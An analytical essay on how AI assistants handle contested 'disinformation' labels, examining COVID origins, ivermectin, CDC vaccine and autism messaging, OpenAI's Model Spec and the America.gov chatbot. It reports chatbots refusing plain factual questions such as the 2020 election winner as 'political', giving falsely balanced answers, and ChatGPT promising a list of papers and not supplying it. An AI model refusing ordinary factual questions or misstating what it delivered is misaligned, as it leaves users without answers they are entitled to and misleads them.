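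Another difficulty is that an assistant that responds to arguments will be influenced by people who are good at making them, including clever contrarians. A determined advocate can search thousands of pages for ten details that look suspicious. Even if each detail is real, the strength of the evidence depends on how easily the advocate could have found ten such details if the claim were false. Suppose a skilled advocate can build an impressive case for 90% of true claims and 80% of false ones. An assistant that starts out 50% confident in a claim should then become only 53% confident after hearing an impressive case for it.

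That answers the worry in principle, but the assistant still has to guess the two percentages, and it usually hears from only one advocate at a time. The discount also applies to dissenters who are right. A doctor who is the first to notice a real side effect will look much like a crank who has imagined one, at least until someone examines the cases. The assistant should therefore give little weight to eloquence and more to specific predictions or records that others can check, although this will sometimes make it slow to recognise a good objection.

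Some issuers also hold evidence that an assistant cannot see. An intelligence agency that attributes a set of accounts to a foreign state may have intercepted messages, and a drug regulator may have confidential safety reports. An assistant that weighs the evidence independently can treat the label as evidence of what those files contain. The label is stronger evidence if the agency's earlier attributions held up once it published its evidence, or if legislators from opposing parties read the files and agreed. However, governments choose what to publish, and they have little reason to publish their mistakes. When the question is who ran a covert campaign, the agency's statement may be almost the only evidence available. The assistant then mostly defers to the agency, but it can tell the user how much the attribution depends on files that outsiders have not seen.

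In the constitution, Askell and colleagues also say that clear rules make most sense when errors would be very serious, when individual judgement may not be robust enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would encourage manipulation. A question about the maximum dose of a drug arguably meets all of these conditions, so an assistant might follow the official limit there even if it generally weighs evidence for itself. A question about whether a platform was right to label a post in 2020 is much less urgent, and an error is easier to correct.

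### An independent answer on the lab leak

An assistant following this procedure would answer "They called the lab leak disinformation. Was it?" by giving its own estimate as well as a verdict on the label:

> For the most part, the claim that COVID-19 came from a laboratory accident was not disinformation. Nobody had proved it in 2020, and nobody has proved it since, but the evidence was never good enough to call it false. There is also little sign that most people who raised it were lying. Platforms that removed it relied largely on health authorities, so their labels were not separate findings. A natural spillover from animals looks more likely than a laboratory accident, at perhaps two to one, but that is a judgement from incomplete evidence, and US intelligence agencies have reached different conclusions. The claim that someone deliberately released the virus as a weapon has very little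 support. Early patient records from Wuhan, or the laboratory's records of the viruses it held, could change these odds a good deal.

The "two to one" estimate gives the user more information than the WHO's position does, but it is also the easiest part to attack. Another assistant could read the same evidence and say even odds, or four to one, and nobody can yet show which is right. Users who already favour one explanation may see the number as a political opinion, and a company with customers in both parties may wonder why its assistant should give odds at all.

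## The case for staying neutral

Neutrality can mean describing a dispute without ruling on it. One attraction of this policy is that nobody can accuse an assistant of giving the wrong odds on the lab leak if it gives none. People also use the word for two other policies, and the three lead to quite different answers.

When asked about the viral post on a blood-pressure drug and strokes, an assistant could set out the agency's and the critics' evidence and leave the verdict to the user. It could say plainly whether the drug causes strokes but take no side on whether platforms should have removed the post. Or it could abstain, declining to discuss the post at all and suggesting that the user ask a pharmacist.

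### What each policy has in its favour

The best argument for describing both sides is that it respects the user's judgement. Users who see the evidence can notice a mistake in it, instead of having to accept or reject a verdict whole. But as Hardwig argues, laypeople often can't assess the evidence themselves. If two trials conflict and the assistant doesn't mention that one was ten times larger and better run, most users can't work that out, so letting them decide for themselves has little value.

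A different reason to answer the factual questions and leave the value questions open is Anthropic's concern about one model nudging a great many people. Suppose a thousand human advisers each lean left or right by about 10 points, independently of one another. Their average lean will typically be about a third of a point, because most of the leanings cancel out. If everyone consults a single model that leans by 10 points, the average lean stays at 10. The same applies to factual errors, but other people can check those against records. No record can establish that a platform should have left a post up, so a model's lean on that question could go uncorrected for years.

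Facts and values are not always easy to separate. Whether election fraud was "widespread" depends partly on how much fraud a person thinks is tolerable. An assistant can often avoid making that judgment by giving the number of proven cases and the winning margin, and letting the user decide whether the word fits.

Abstention makes most sense for services that need the trust of people in every party. A tax agency's chatbot has no need to discuss elections, and a taxpayer who stops trusting it over an election answer may then ignore its correct advice about a refund. The argument is weaker for a general-purpose assistant, since people go to it for answers. The Washington Post's *Microsoft, Google and Amazon chatbots can't say who won the 2020 election* (2024) reports that Google's Gemini answered that question by saying it was still learning how to respond and suggesting a Google search. This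 probably won little trust from anyone, since the refusal may look cowardly to people who know that Joe Biden won and may seem to support the belief of others that he didn't.

### OpenAI's objectivity rule

*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec OpenAI's "formal framework for model behavior". In the versions published in 2025, the rule "Assume an objective point of view" requires models to describe significant views fairly, particularly those that reliable sources support. Models must also make clear how much support each view has and give it attention in proportion to that support, so that they don't exaggerate the importance of views with little factual backing.

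Under this rule, an assistant doesn't automatically give both sides of a dispute over a label equal space. If a user asks whether fraud decided the 2020 election, the assistant should spend most of its answer on the audits, recounts and court cases, and describe more briefly what the other side believes. It would give the lab leak theory much more space than the fraud claim, because more of the evidence is still in dispute.

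thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists the objectivity rule among those that OpenAI set at "user level" in early 2025, which means that it is a default and users can change it. Another rule at the same level covers requests for perspectives from any point on the opinion spectrum. Someone can therefore still ask for the best case that a label was wrong, and get it without a rebuttal in every paragraph.

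Under OpenAI's Model Spec, developers may give an assistant a style or a specialised role, but may not present it as neutral while secretly pushing an agenda, according to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*. The Model Spec also bars models from steering users by selective emphasis or by leaving out important perspectives. In the February 2025 version, OpenAI listed refusing to engage with controversial topics as a possible form of steering, so it accepts that abstention can favour a side.

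OpenAI's rule is incomplete where it matters most for labels, because a model that gives each view attention in proportion to its support must first decide how much support the view has, and among whom. Tens of millions of Americans have believed that fraud decided the 2020 election, but that view has almost no support from evidence and reliable sources, which is the kind of support OpenAI clearly means. To apply the rule, the model must either trust some authority to identify that evidence and those sources or assess the evidence itself. A proportionate description of a dispute therefore depends on the model's verdict, even if the model never states it.

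OpenAI reported in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that its models followed the spec much better than its best system had the previous May, but still had significant room to improve.

### The US order on "woke AI"

Companies that sell language models to the US government have a contractual reason to stay neutral. President Trump's order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, signed on 23 July 2025, sets out two principles for the models that federal agencies buy.

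"Truth-seeking" means that a model answers truthfully when users ask for facts or analysis. It must put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means that a model is a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as an example of such a dogma. Developers may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily see them.

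The Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees federal agencies, issued guidance on the order in December 2025. It told agencies to write both principles into their contracts for language models and to update their purchasing procedures by March 2026. Vendors must supply documents such as an acceptable use policy and a summary of how they built and tested the model, and give users a way to report answers that break the principles. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor broke the principles and didn't fix the problem, the order makes the vendor liable for the cost of shutting the system down.

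The two principles don't conflict if they are read narrowly. The order forbids manipulating answers in favour of a dogma, and giving a true answer that embarrasses one party is not manipulation. For example, a model that says Biden won in 2020 satisfies both principles.

The order's requirements for truth-seeking and neutrality can conflict once someone has to decide what counts as a dogma. Its description of DEI includes unconscious bias and systemic racism, and both involve claims that researchers can test. Suppose a user asks whether lenders turn down black applicants more often than white applicants with the same finances. Truth-seeking requires the model to report the studies, whatever they found. A vendor might soften an accurate summary for fear that an official will read it as ideology. This can happen even if no one enforces the order, because the agencies that judge compliance answer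 to a president who is a party to many of the disputes. A future administration with different views could use the same wording to press vendors the other way.

The clause about uncertainty is the most useful part for contested labels. It would have been a good rule for the health agencies and platforms that published yes-or-no verdicts in 2020. But a vendor that wants to avoid trouble could also use it to justify calling settled questions uncertain, and preventing that depends heavily on how "reliable information" is interpreted.

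### The America.gov chatbot

On 29 September 2026 the US government launched America.gov, a website with a chatbot that runs on Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok. The government promised "simple answers only from official government sources", which in effect meant deferring to official records. Within hours the chatbot was giving answers that contradicted the president who had unveiled it.

Weissert (2026) reports in *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* that when Associated Press reporters questioned the site, it said official sources did not show that widespread fraud had changed the 2020 result, though "isolated election crimes did occur". It also said that the Constitution bars anyone from being elected president more than twice, that the Pentagon houses the Department of Defense (which Trump has rebranded the Department of War), and that recent warming comes largely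 from human emissions.

*Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026), a newsletter article openly hostile to the administration, gives further examples. Trump had said the United States required 72 "jabs" for children, and the chatbot replied that the CDC issues guidance to clinicians and does not require that number. Trump had also said tens of thousands of farms and ranches went bankrupt under Biden. The chatbot gave a figure of 139 farm bankruptcies in 2023 under Chapter 12, the part of bankruptcy law written for family farms.

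The chatbot soon stopped giving some of these answers. Weissert reports that the change began while Trump was still speaking at the launch event, though many accounts place it a day after the launch. When asked again about 2020, the chatbot said it could not answer "political questions", and it said the same when asked whether Trump had been impeached or convicted of felonies. Legum found that it answered a question about grocery prices on Tuesday morning, refused it that afternoon, and was answering such questions again by the evening.

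On Wednesday the chatbot began refusing again, at least for some people. The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) quotes its new reply to the question about fraud: "I do not provide political commentary or analysis of past elections." The same day, the chatbot still rejected Trump's claim that inflation under Biden was the worst ever. *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the chatbot refused to answer Lotz at about 9:15 that morning but told a colleague in Arkansas that Biden had won. By the time the article came out that afternoon, Lotz was getting direct answers again too.

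Nobody outside the project has established why the site refused to answer. David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at the Office of Personnel Management, gave Lotz several innocent explanations. A question may be so close to the limit of what the model treats as too political that chance decides whether it answers. Gemini and Grok may also handle the question differently, and the site stores some answers for up to two hours. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an organisation that evaluates AI systems, agreed that it could be chance but said the site's guardrails might also be shaping answers to suit the president or his party. The White House said only that it would keep updating the site to provide accurate information. The headline on Weissert's article blames the White House for the refusals, which goes further than the evidence did.

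Whatever the cause, the refusals were a poor form of neutrality. The reply Lotz received began, "I only answer questions about U.S. government services and official information." The electoral vote count is official information, published by the National Archives. A rule against political commentary had come to block a fact that one politician disputes. And because the chatbot went on correcting the president about inflation, users could reasonably ask why it treated his claim about the election as political but not his claim about inflation.

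The direct answers had a political downside. Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator, posted a screenshot with the comment "Finally, a straight answer from someone in the Trump administration". A Republican who saw that post might conclude that the site was working for the Democrats. Supporters of abstention could say that a service for looking up benefits should have stayed out of the dispute from the start. That argument would be reasonable if the government had published the abstention rule in advance, applied it to claims from both parties and had the chatbot link to the relevant records when it declined to answer.

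In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, Gounder, a doctor and CBS News correspondent, asked the chatbot 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other subjects. It got some right and some wrong. Its health answers cite agencies under Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, including the CDC, which had changed its web page on vaccines and autism the year before. An assistant that repeats only official sources defers to whoever holds office, even though it can look neutral because it adds no opinion of its own. On the day of the launch, Kennedy said that AI could give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country", but that opinion isn't independent of him if it comes from his own agencies.

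The government is expanding the service. On 9 October the Office of Personnel Management released a trial version of a chatbot for federal workforce data, and FedScoop's *OPM launches beta AI chatbot for federal workforce data* (2026) reports that the agency plans to integrate it with America.gov. A version of America.gov due in early 2027 will let people complete applications and renewals, such as enrolling in Medicare. The argument for abstaining on elections will then be stronger, because people who stop using the site over an answer about the 2020 election could also lose a way to complete these applications. People who stop using it because it doesn't give the winner could lose the same access.

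### False balance

Neutral answers can also mislead people without saying anything false, by presenting two sides as equally supported when the evidence favours one. This is called false balance. For example, in Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, which tested models from the period of Meta's Llama 2, Anthropic's Claude described allegations of voter fraud in Georgia in 2020 as "a complex political issue" and did not mention that several official reviews had upheld Biden's win. Current models are far more capable, but they could still make this mistake because it comes from a policy of neutrality as much as from ignorance.

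False balance does more harm when the evidence is more lopsided. Suppose a user reads two equal summaries and concludes that the claim has a 50% chance of being true. A common way to score such a belief is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false), so lower scores are better. A belief of 50% always scores 0.25. If the true probability is p, a user who hears it and believes it scores p × (1 − p) on average.

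| Probability that the claim is true | Average error if the user hears that figure | Average error if the user infers 50% | Cost of false balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 67% | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

When the evidence favours one side by two to one, as it arguably does on the origin of COVID-19, an evenly balanced answer is only slightly less accurate than one that reflects the evidence. When the evidence supports 95% confidence, the loss of accuracy is about seven times as large. The evidence is overwhelmingly against the claim that fraud decided the 2020 election, so treating that claim like the lab leak because both are politically sensitive would be a serious error. An overconfident assistant might also do worse than one that always says 50%. If it tells users 95% when the real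 figure is 60%, the average squared error is about 0.36, compared with 0.25 for an answer of 50%.

Describing both sides and stating how much support each has, as OpenAI's rule requires, may not be a sufficient remedy. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, gave participants a full count of how many experts on a panel took each side of an issue. Some participants also read comments from one expert on each side. They perceived less agreement among the experts than participants who saw only the count, and were worse at telling issues with a strong consensus from issues without one. A chatbot's answer differs from a pair of expert comments, and a user can ask it follow-up questions. Still, the experiments suggest that an assistant should say early on which side the evidence favours, and not give a fringe view its own matching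 paragraph with a percentage at the end.

### Whether neutrality is possible

In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible — But Here Is How to Approximate It*, Fisher, Appel, Park and colleagues (2025) argue that complete neutrality is impossible because people disagree about what neutral means, and because bias enters through training data, algorithms and the way people use a system. Someone writing about the lab leak, for example, has to choose between "theory", "hypothesis" and "allegation", put one side first, and decide whether to mention the story about a deliberately released weapon. None of these choices has a neutral default, and leaving the weapon story out is a judgement about the evidence.

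Fisher and colleagues suggest that developers can still approximate neutrality. They borrow Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and they propose eight techniques that apply to single answers, to whole systems or to the wider market of AI systems.

For a single answer, a model can refuse, avoid the political part of the question, present a range of reasonable views (which Fisher and colleagues call reasonable pluralism), or lean one way and say so. Refusal is the easiest of these to apply consistently and the least useful to the person asking. Reasonable pluralism is more helpful, but someone has to decide which views are reasonable, and people who dispute a label often disagree about that too.

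Being open about a lean seems underrated here. An assistant could tell a user that its answer relies mostly on US health agencies, which had an interest in defending their own advice. That gives the user a specific reason for caution, and the assistant doesn't have to pretend it has no starting point.

The proposal for the market as a whole is to have many systems with different biases. Those biases would partly cancel out, which can't happen when everyone consults one model. But people choose their assistants, and many would probably choose one that agrees with them. The biases might then cancel out across the country while each person is exposed to only one.

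The argument that neutrality is impossible applies equally to deference and independent assessment, since they involve the same choices of wording and emphasis. But it does mean that a company can't deny responsibility for an answer on the grounds that its assistant took no side.

### A neutral answer on the lab leak

An assistant that describes both sides and leaves the value question open might answer "They called the lab leak disinformation. Was it?" like this:

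> Some health experts, journalists and platforms did treat the laboratory accident hypothesis as false or as a conspiracy theory, and some later changed their position. Disinformation usually means a false claim spread to deceive, and nobody has proved or disproved this hypothesis. Scientists who favour a natural origin point to early cases clustered around a Wuhan market that sold live animals, and most published research supports them. People who favour an accident point out that a laboratory in Wuhan studied related viruses, that nobody has found an infected animal from the market, and that China has withheld records. US intelligence agencies disagree with one another. Whether platforms should have removed posts about the hypothesis depends on how you weigh open debate against the risk of spreading false claims in an emergency.

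This gives the user most of what the independent answer did, without the odds. It still isn't perfectly neutral, because the remark about published research shows which side the evidence favors. Cutting that remark would create a false balance.

Many users will respond by asking which side is more likely to be right. The assistant can then give an estimate, which means ruling on the dispute after all, or repeat the two sides. Repeating them is hard to defend as respect for the user's judgement, because the user has already read both sides and is asking for help weighing them.

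## How the labels held up: COVID-19 and vaccines

How much an assistant should rely on a disinformation label depends on how accurate similar labels have proved. Several labels from the pandemic are now old enough to check. A fair check compares each label with the evidence its issuer had at the time, because the outcome alone doesn't show how well the issuer reasoned.

### The laboratory accident in 2020

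On 19 February 2020 The Lancet published a letter in which 27 scientists said they "strongly condemn conspiracy theories suggesting that COVID-19 does not have a natural origin". They had some good evidence. Several teams had sequenced the virus and found that it resembled bat coronaviruses, and the viruses behind SARS and MERS had reached people through animals. But nobody had found an infected animal in Wuhan, or examined the records of the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which studied bat coronaviruses. A laboratory accident was also plausible, since the SARS virus had escaped from a Beijing laboratory in 2004.

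Peter Daszak, who organised the letter, ran EcoHealth Alliance, a research organisation that had passed US grant money to the Wuhan institute. The signatories declared no competing interests, and The Lancet published a fuller disclosure from Daszak only in June 2021. An assistant that followed Goldman's advice to check experts' interests could have found Daszak's connection to the institute at the time, because he had been publishing papers with its researchers for years.

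In March 2020 the biologist Kristian Andersen and four colleagues made a more detailed case in *The proximal origin of SARS-CoV-2*, published in Nature Medicine. They pointed out that the virus bound well to human cells, but in a way that computer models would not have predicted, so a designer would probably not have chosen it. They saw no sign that a laboratory had built it from any known virus. Pangolin viruses had a very similar binding region, so such a region could evidently arise naturally. They concluded that the virus was not a laboratory construct and said they did not believe that "any type of laboratory-based scenario is plausible".

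That last claim went beyond their evidence. A natural-looking genome is about equally likely whether a researcher caught an unmodified bat virus from a sample or a farmer caught it from an animal, so it barely changes the odds between the two. Andersen and his colleagues also argued that the virus had not adapted in laboratory cell cultures, but that does not rule out an accident with an unmodified virus.

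Congressional investigators later released messages in which Andersen told colleagues in early February 2020 that a laboratory escape was very likely. He and his co-authors say they changed their minds as evidence came in. Still, people who read the confident conclusion in March could not tell that its lead author had leaned the other way only weeks earlier.

Journalists often treated separate claims as one. In February 2020 Senator Tom Cotton said that someone should ask whether the virus came from the Wuhan laboratory, and conceded that he had no evidence it did. The Washington Post called this a debunked conspiracy theory, relying partly on experts who had rejected a different claim, that the virus was an engineered weapon. The Post withdrew the terms "debunked" and "conspiracy theory" in 2021.

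A calibrated assistant might have answered like this in March 2020:

The virus probably reached people from animals, as earlier coronaviruses did. An accident at a Wuhan laboratory that studies such viruses is also possible, and there has been no independent investigation of it. A reasonable guess is odds of four to one in favour of animals. The genome makes deliberate engineering look unlikely, but it provides little evidence for or against an accident with a natural virus.

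Another careful reader might have said ten to one. Neither figure would have justified the word "debunked".

### Facebook's rule

On 8 February 2021, after consulting the WHO and other health bodies, Facebook added the claim that COVID-19 was "man-made or manufactured" to the list of falsehoods it removed. The rule's wording did not cover a laboratory accident with a natural virus, though many users and journalists thought it did. On 9 February, the WHO's international team called a laboratory origin "extremely unlikely". The team had not audited the laboratories, and when it published its report in March, the WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said the question needed further investigation.

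In May, 18 scientists wrote in *Science* that both explanations remained viable. On 26 May President Biden announced that he had ordered a 90-day intelligence review, and Facebook dropped the rule the same day, citing the continuing investigations. Researchers had learned very little about the virus's origin since February. Prominent scientists and officials had mainly changed what they would say in public, which suggests that the rule was too confident from the start. A calibrated answer on the day Facebook introduced the rule would have been close to a calibrated answer in March 2020, with a little more doubt about a natural origin because a year of searching had not turned up an infected animal.

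### What investigators know now

Evidence for a natural origin has grown in some ways. In 2022 researchers showed that the earliest known cases clustered around the Huanan market, including cases with no known link to it. Others later found genetic material from raccoon dogs, which can catch the virus, in market samples that also contained the virus. But nobody has found an infected animal from the market, and the clustering could partly reflect where doctors looked for cases.

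On the other side, EcoHealth Alliance, the Wuhan institute and American partners proposed inserting a furin cleavage site into bat coronaviruses in a 2018 grant application that later leaked. The virus behind COVID-19 has such a site, which its known close relatives lack. The US defence research agency DARPA rejected the proposal, and no one has shown that anybody carried out the work.

US intelligence agencies remain divided. After the CIA announced a new position in January 2025, the published views were as follows:

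| Body | More likely origin | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| FBI | Laboratory | Moderate |
| Department of Energy | Laboratory | Low |
| CIA | Laboratory | Low |
| National Intelligence Council and four unnamed agencies | Natural | Low |
| One other unnamed agency | Undecided | – |

"Low confidence" means that the information is thin, fragmentary or hard to corroborate, so the CIA's position is roughly that an accident looks more likely but it would not be surprised to be wrong. Counting the agencies as independent votes would also be a mistake, because they share much of their intelligence.

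In June 2025, the WHO's Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens (SAGO) published its report, which assessed genomic, environmental, animal and biosafety evidence, along with other bodies' reports (SAGO, 2025). According to the WHO (2025), the panel concluded that the weight of available evidence suggested a spillover from animals, either directly from bats or through another species. China had not provided hundreds of early viral sequences, details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, or information about the laboratories' work and safety, so Tedros said that all hypotheses had to remain open. CIDRAP's *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring* quotes him as saying that neither the WHO nor SAGO had seen other governments' intelligence reports or the data behind them. The WHO and the CIA therefore based their views on partly different evidence, and nobody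 outside the intelligence agencies can properly combine the two.

News coverage made the panel sound more evenly split than it was. The Express Tribune published an AFP article, *WHO says all Covid origin theories still open* (2025), that called the investigation inconclusive. That description is accurate, but an assistant that retrieved only the headline could easily give the two explanations equal weight, which SAGO did not. The first panel's term has since ended, and the WHO has called for new members.

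Because nobody knows how the pandemic began, critics cannot yet say that the 2020 labels were false. They can say that the labels were overconfident, but even a final answer would not settle that. An issuer might have given a laboratory accident a 1% chance in 2020, and an assistant might have given it 20%. If investigators prove a natural origin, the issuer's squared error will be 0.0001 and the assistant's 0.04, so the issuer will look better even if its 1% was overconfident. If they prove an accident, the errors will be 0.98 and 0.64. To judge whether an issuer was calibrated, people need either many of its verdicts or a close look at the evidence behind this one.

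The claim that China built the virus as a weapon has held up much worse. It circulated widely in early 2020, helped by a preprint that claimed to find suspicious similarities to HIV and was withdrawn within days. By 2023 every US intelligence agency, including those that favoured a laboratory accident, had concluded that the virus was not developed as a biological weapon. "Very unlikely" was the right answer in February 2020 and still is. Many issuers used this weak claim to dismiss the stronger claim of a laboratory accident, and some of their critics now use the possibility of an accident to revive the weapon story.

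### A label that held up: ivermectin

Some labels, such as those on the claim that vaccines contained microchips, were never in serious doubt. The labels on claims about ivermectin are a better test. The drug treats parasitic worms in people and livestock, and in 2020 an Australian team found that it stopped the coronavirus in cultured cells, but at concentrations far above those that normal doses produce in the body. Researchers then reported large benefits in several small trials. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned people not to take the drug for COVID-19, and YouTube banned claims that it worked.

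At the start of 2021, the claim that ivermectin worked against COVID-19 was unproven, but it was too early to label it false. In January, a treatment panel at the US National Institutes of Health said that the evidence was insufficient to recommend for or against the drug. A well-calibrated assistant might have put the chance of a worthwhile benefit at 10% to 20%, since most drugs that look promising in cell cultures fail in patients. That estimate should have fallen in July, when a preprint server withdrew one of the most favourable trials after researchers found signs of fabricated data.

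Large trials then showed that ivermectin helped little, if at all. In the Brazilian TOGETHER trial, researchers gave 1,358 high-risk patients either ivermectin or a placebo. Of those on ivermectin, 14.7% needed hospital care or long observation in an emergency unit, compared with 16.3% of those on the placebo, a difference that chance could easily produce. In an American trial with 1,591 patients, the typical recovery time was 12 days with the drug and 13 without. In a British trial, patients on ivermectin reported recovering about two days sooner, but they knew they were taking it, and the drug had no clear effect on hospital admissions or deaths.

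The tone of the FDA's posts about ivermectin was a bigger problem than their science. The best-known post, in August 2021, told readers that they were not horses, although many patients had prescriptions for the human version. In 2024 the agency settled a lawsuit by doctors and agreed to delete that post and others. It conceded nothing about the trials, though some people took the settlement as a sign that the drug works.

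### An official message that went too far

On 29 March 2021 Rochelle Walensky, then director of the CDC, said on television that the agency's data suggested vaccinated people "do not carry the virus". The CDC published the data the same day. Researchers had tested 3,950 health workers and other front-line staff every week, and found that two doses of an mRNA vaccine reduced infections by about 90%. Vaccinated people who did get infected could still carry the virus, and the researchers had not measured how often they passed it on.

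A CDC spokesperson qualified the remark within days, but in July President Biden told a town hall audience that vaccinated people would not get COVID-19. YouTube's ban on claims that a vaccine guaranteed protection arguably covered that statement. The Delta variant was spreading by then. In an outbreak that month in Barnstable County, Massachusetts, 74% of 469 cases were in fully vaccinated people. The outbreak showed that breakthrough infections could be common, but not that the vaccines had failed, since most adults there had received them.

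British researchers later estimated that two doses of the Pfizer vaccine cut transmission from an infected person by 68% for the Alpha variant and 50% for Delta, and that the effect faded over three months. So the opposite slogan, that the vaccines never reduced transmission, is also wrong.

The evidence available in March 2021 was enough for an assistant to say accurately that vaccinated people were much less likely to catch the virus and therefore to spread it, that some still would, and that nobody yet knew how long the protection would last or how well it would work against new variants.

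### When the authority moved away from the evidence

The CDC used to state on its website that studies had shown no link between vaccines and autism. On 19 November 2025 it replaced that page with a new one, *Autism and Vaccines*. There the CDC wrote that "vaccines do not cause autism" is "not an evidence-based claim" because, it said, studies had not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism. It also accused health authorities of ignoring studies that supported a link. The contested label in this case is "not an evidence-based claim", which the CDC applied to a statement it had itself made for years.

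The original scare came from a 1998 paper on 12 children by the British doctor Andrew Wakefield, which suggested a link between autism and the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. According to CSPI, an American consumer group, a law firm seeking evidence against vaccine manufacturers had paid Wakefield £150 an hour. The Lancet retracted the paper in 2010. Researchers have since tested the idea on a very large scale, and then tested later versions that blamed other vaccines or ingredients.

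| Study | Children | What researchers tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark, 2002 | 537,303 | MMR | No increase in autism |
| Britain, 2004 | 1,294 with autism or a related condition, 4,469 without | MMR | No association |
| United States, 2013 | 256 with autism, 752 without | Total exposure to vaccine antigens in the first two years | No association |
| Denmark, 2019 | 657,461 | MMR | No increase in autism |
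| Denmark, 2025 | About 1.2 million | Aluminium in early childhood vaccines | No increase in autism |

The 2019 study shows roughly how small any hidden effect would have to be. About 1% of the children had an autism diagnosis. Vaccinated children were diagnosed at 0.93 times the rate of unvaccinated children, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.85 to 1.02. At the top of that range, the vaccine would add about two diagnoses for every 10,000 children. No study of this kind can rule out an effect slightly above zero, so "not ruled out" could be said of any vaccine, food or medicine.

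The CDC's best argument concerns vaccines other than MMR. In 2012 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government, found the evidence "inadequate to accept or reject" a link between autism and the vaccine for diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Its conclusion on MMR was much firmer. The CDC is right that researchers have not tested every infant vaccine separately. But *Revised CDC Website About Autism and Vaccines Is Not Evidence-Based*, a FactCheck.org article, points out that they have studied most of them in some way, by testing ingredients or combined exposure. Several of these vaccines contain aluminium, which is why the 2025 study matters here.

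The CDC also holds the two sides to different standards. It discounts the MMR studies because they are observational, although a randomised trial would mean leaving children unprotected against measles. Yet it cites a 2014 study that only compared national trends in autism with trends in vaccine aluminium. The CDC also says that about half of surveyed parents of autistic children blame vaccines. According to Larson (2025), a vaccine researcher who asked the government to correct the page, 77 parents answered that survey. Larson also traces a reported threefold risk from the hepatitis B vaccine to a study with 33 autistic children, nine of whom had received the early dose. These two objections are important and easy to check, but not all of Larson's objections are sound. For instance, Larson objects to the term "mitochondrial disorders", which is established in medicine.

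The CDC picked out a 67% higher risk of Asperger's syndrome in one subgroup of the 2025 Danish study. The editor of the journal that published the study told FactCheck.org that the secondary analyses included more than 540 comparisons. If aluminium had no effect and each comparison had a 5% chance of a false positive, about 27 would look significant by luck. An assistant that finds one alarming result in a long appendix should check how many comparisons the study made.

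Medical bodies objected within a day. American College of Physicians' *Statement from Leading Medical, Health and Patient Advocacy Groups* (2025) describes decades of research as unanimous, saying researchers "have come to the same conclusion". That slightly overstates the case, given the Institute of Medicine's caution in 2012. AUCD's *Leading Autism and Disability Organizations Statement on CDC’s Vaccines and Autism Page* (2025) is more careful, acknowledging that a limited number of studies had suggested otherwise. The president of the American Academy of Pediatrics cited more than 40 high-quality studies covering over 5.6 million people in seven countries. In December a WHO expert committee reviewed the research again and found no causal link. All these organisations relied on much the same research, so their statements are not separate findings.

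FactCheck.org cites press reports that the CDC's career staff had no part in the update to the page and did not know of it, and Kennedy later said he had ordered it himself. The heading "Vaccines do not cause autism" stayed, with an asterisk. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) explains that Bill Cassidy, a Republican senator and doctor whose support Kennedy needed to become health secretary, had said Kennedy promised to leave such statements on the website. According to a footnote on the page, the heading remained only because of that agreement.

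In July 2026 the CDC replaced the footnote with a note that scientists have not identified the root causes of autism. Disability Scoop's *CDC Faces Renewed Criticism Over Stance On Autism, Vaccines* (2026) reports that the rest of the page stayed the same, so the heading still contradicts the text below it. On 10 August President Trump ordered a reduction in recommended childhood vaccines and publicly blamed the shots for rising autism, though the order does not mention autism directly. Seitz and Armour (2026), in *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls*, report that Kennedy's research programme had by then produced no evidence of a link.

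On the day the page changed, a calibrated answer would have been almost the same as the day before:

> Vaccines almost certainly don't cause autism. The evidence is strongest for the MMR vaccine, which researchers have studied in more than a million children. They have tested fewer of the other infant vaccines individually, but studies of their ingredients and of combined exposure have found no link either. The CDC changed its website today to say that the question is open. It did not cite new research that would justify the change.

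ACSH's *Vaccines, Autism, and a CDC That Blinked* recommends that health agencies describe vaccines' real risks and state "without qualification" that autism is not among them. A parent who asks a short question probably needs a short answer, but if an assistant hides the difference between the evidence on MMR and on other vaccines, the parent is left to learn about it from the CDC's page, where it looks as if doctors had concealed it.

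### How chatbots handled the change

There is little public testing of this. In October 2026 a behavioural economics centre at the University of Pennsylvania asked ChatGPT a series of questions about measles vaccination. Ross (2026), in *CHIBE tested ChatGPT on measles vaccine questions*, reports that ChatGPT answered that the best available evidence shows the vaccine does not cause autism, and cited the CDC's advice on doses. Its answers therefore followed the agency's guidance where the evidence supported it, but did not repeat the new position on autism.

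ChatGPT did less well on a harder request, when the testers asked for key papers on the MMR vaccine's health risks. It promised to separate papers on real side effects from contradicted or retracted ones, but didn't list any papers. The vaccine has real risks, including occasional seizures from fever, and an assistant that won't name them gives a sceptical parent a reason to distrust the rest of its answer.

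The centre called its test informal, and the test covered the vaccine with the strongest evidence. Testing chatbots on the hepatitis B or whooping cough vaccines, with the CDC's page among the search results, would reveal more. Chatbots limited to official sources, such as America.gov, are at greater risk.

### What the cases imply for deference

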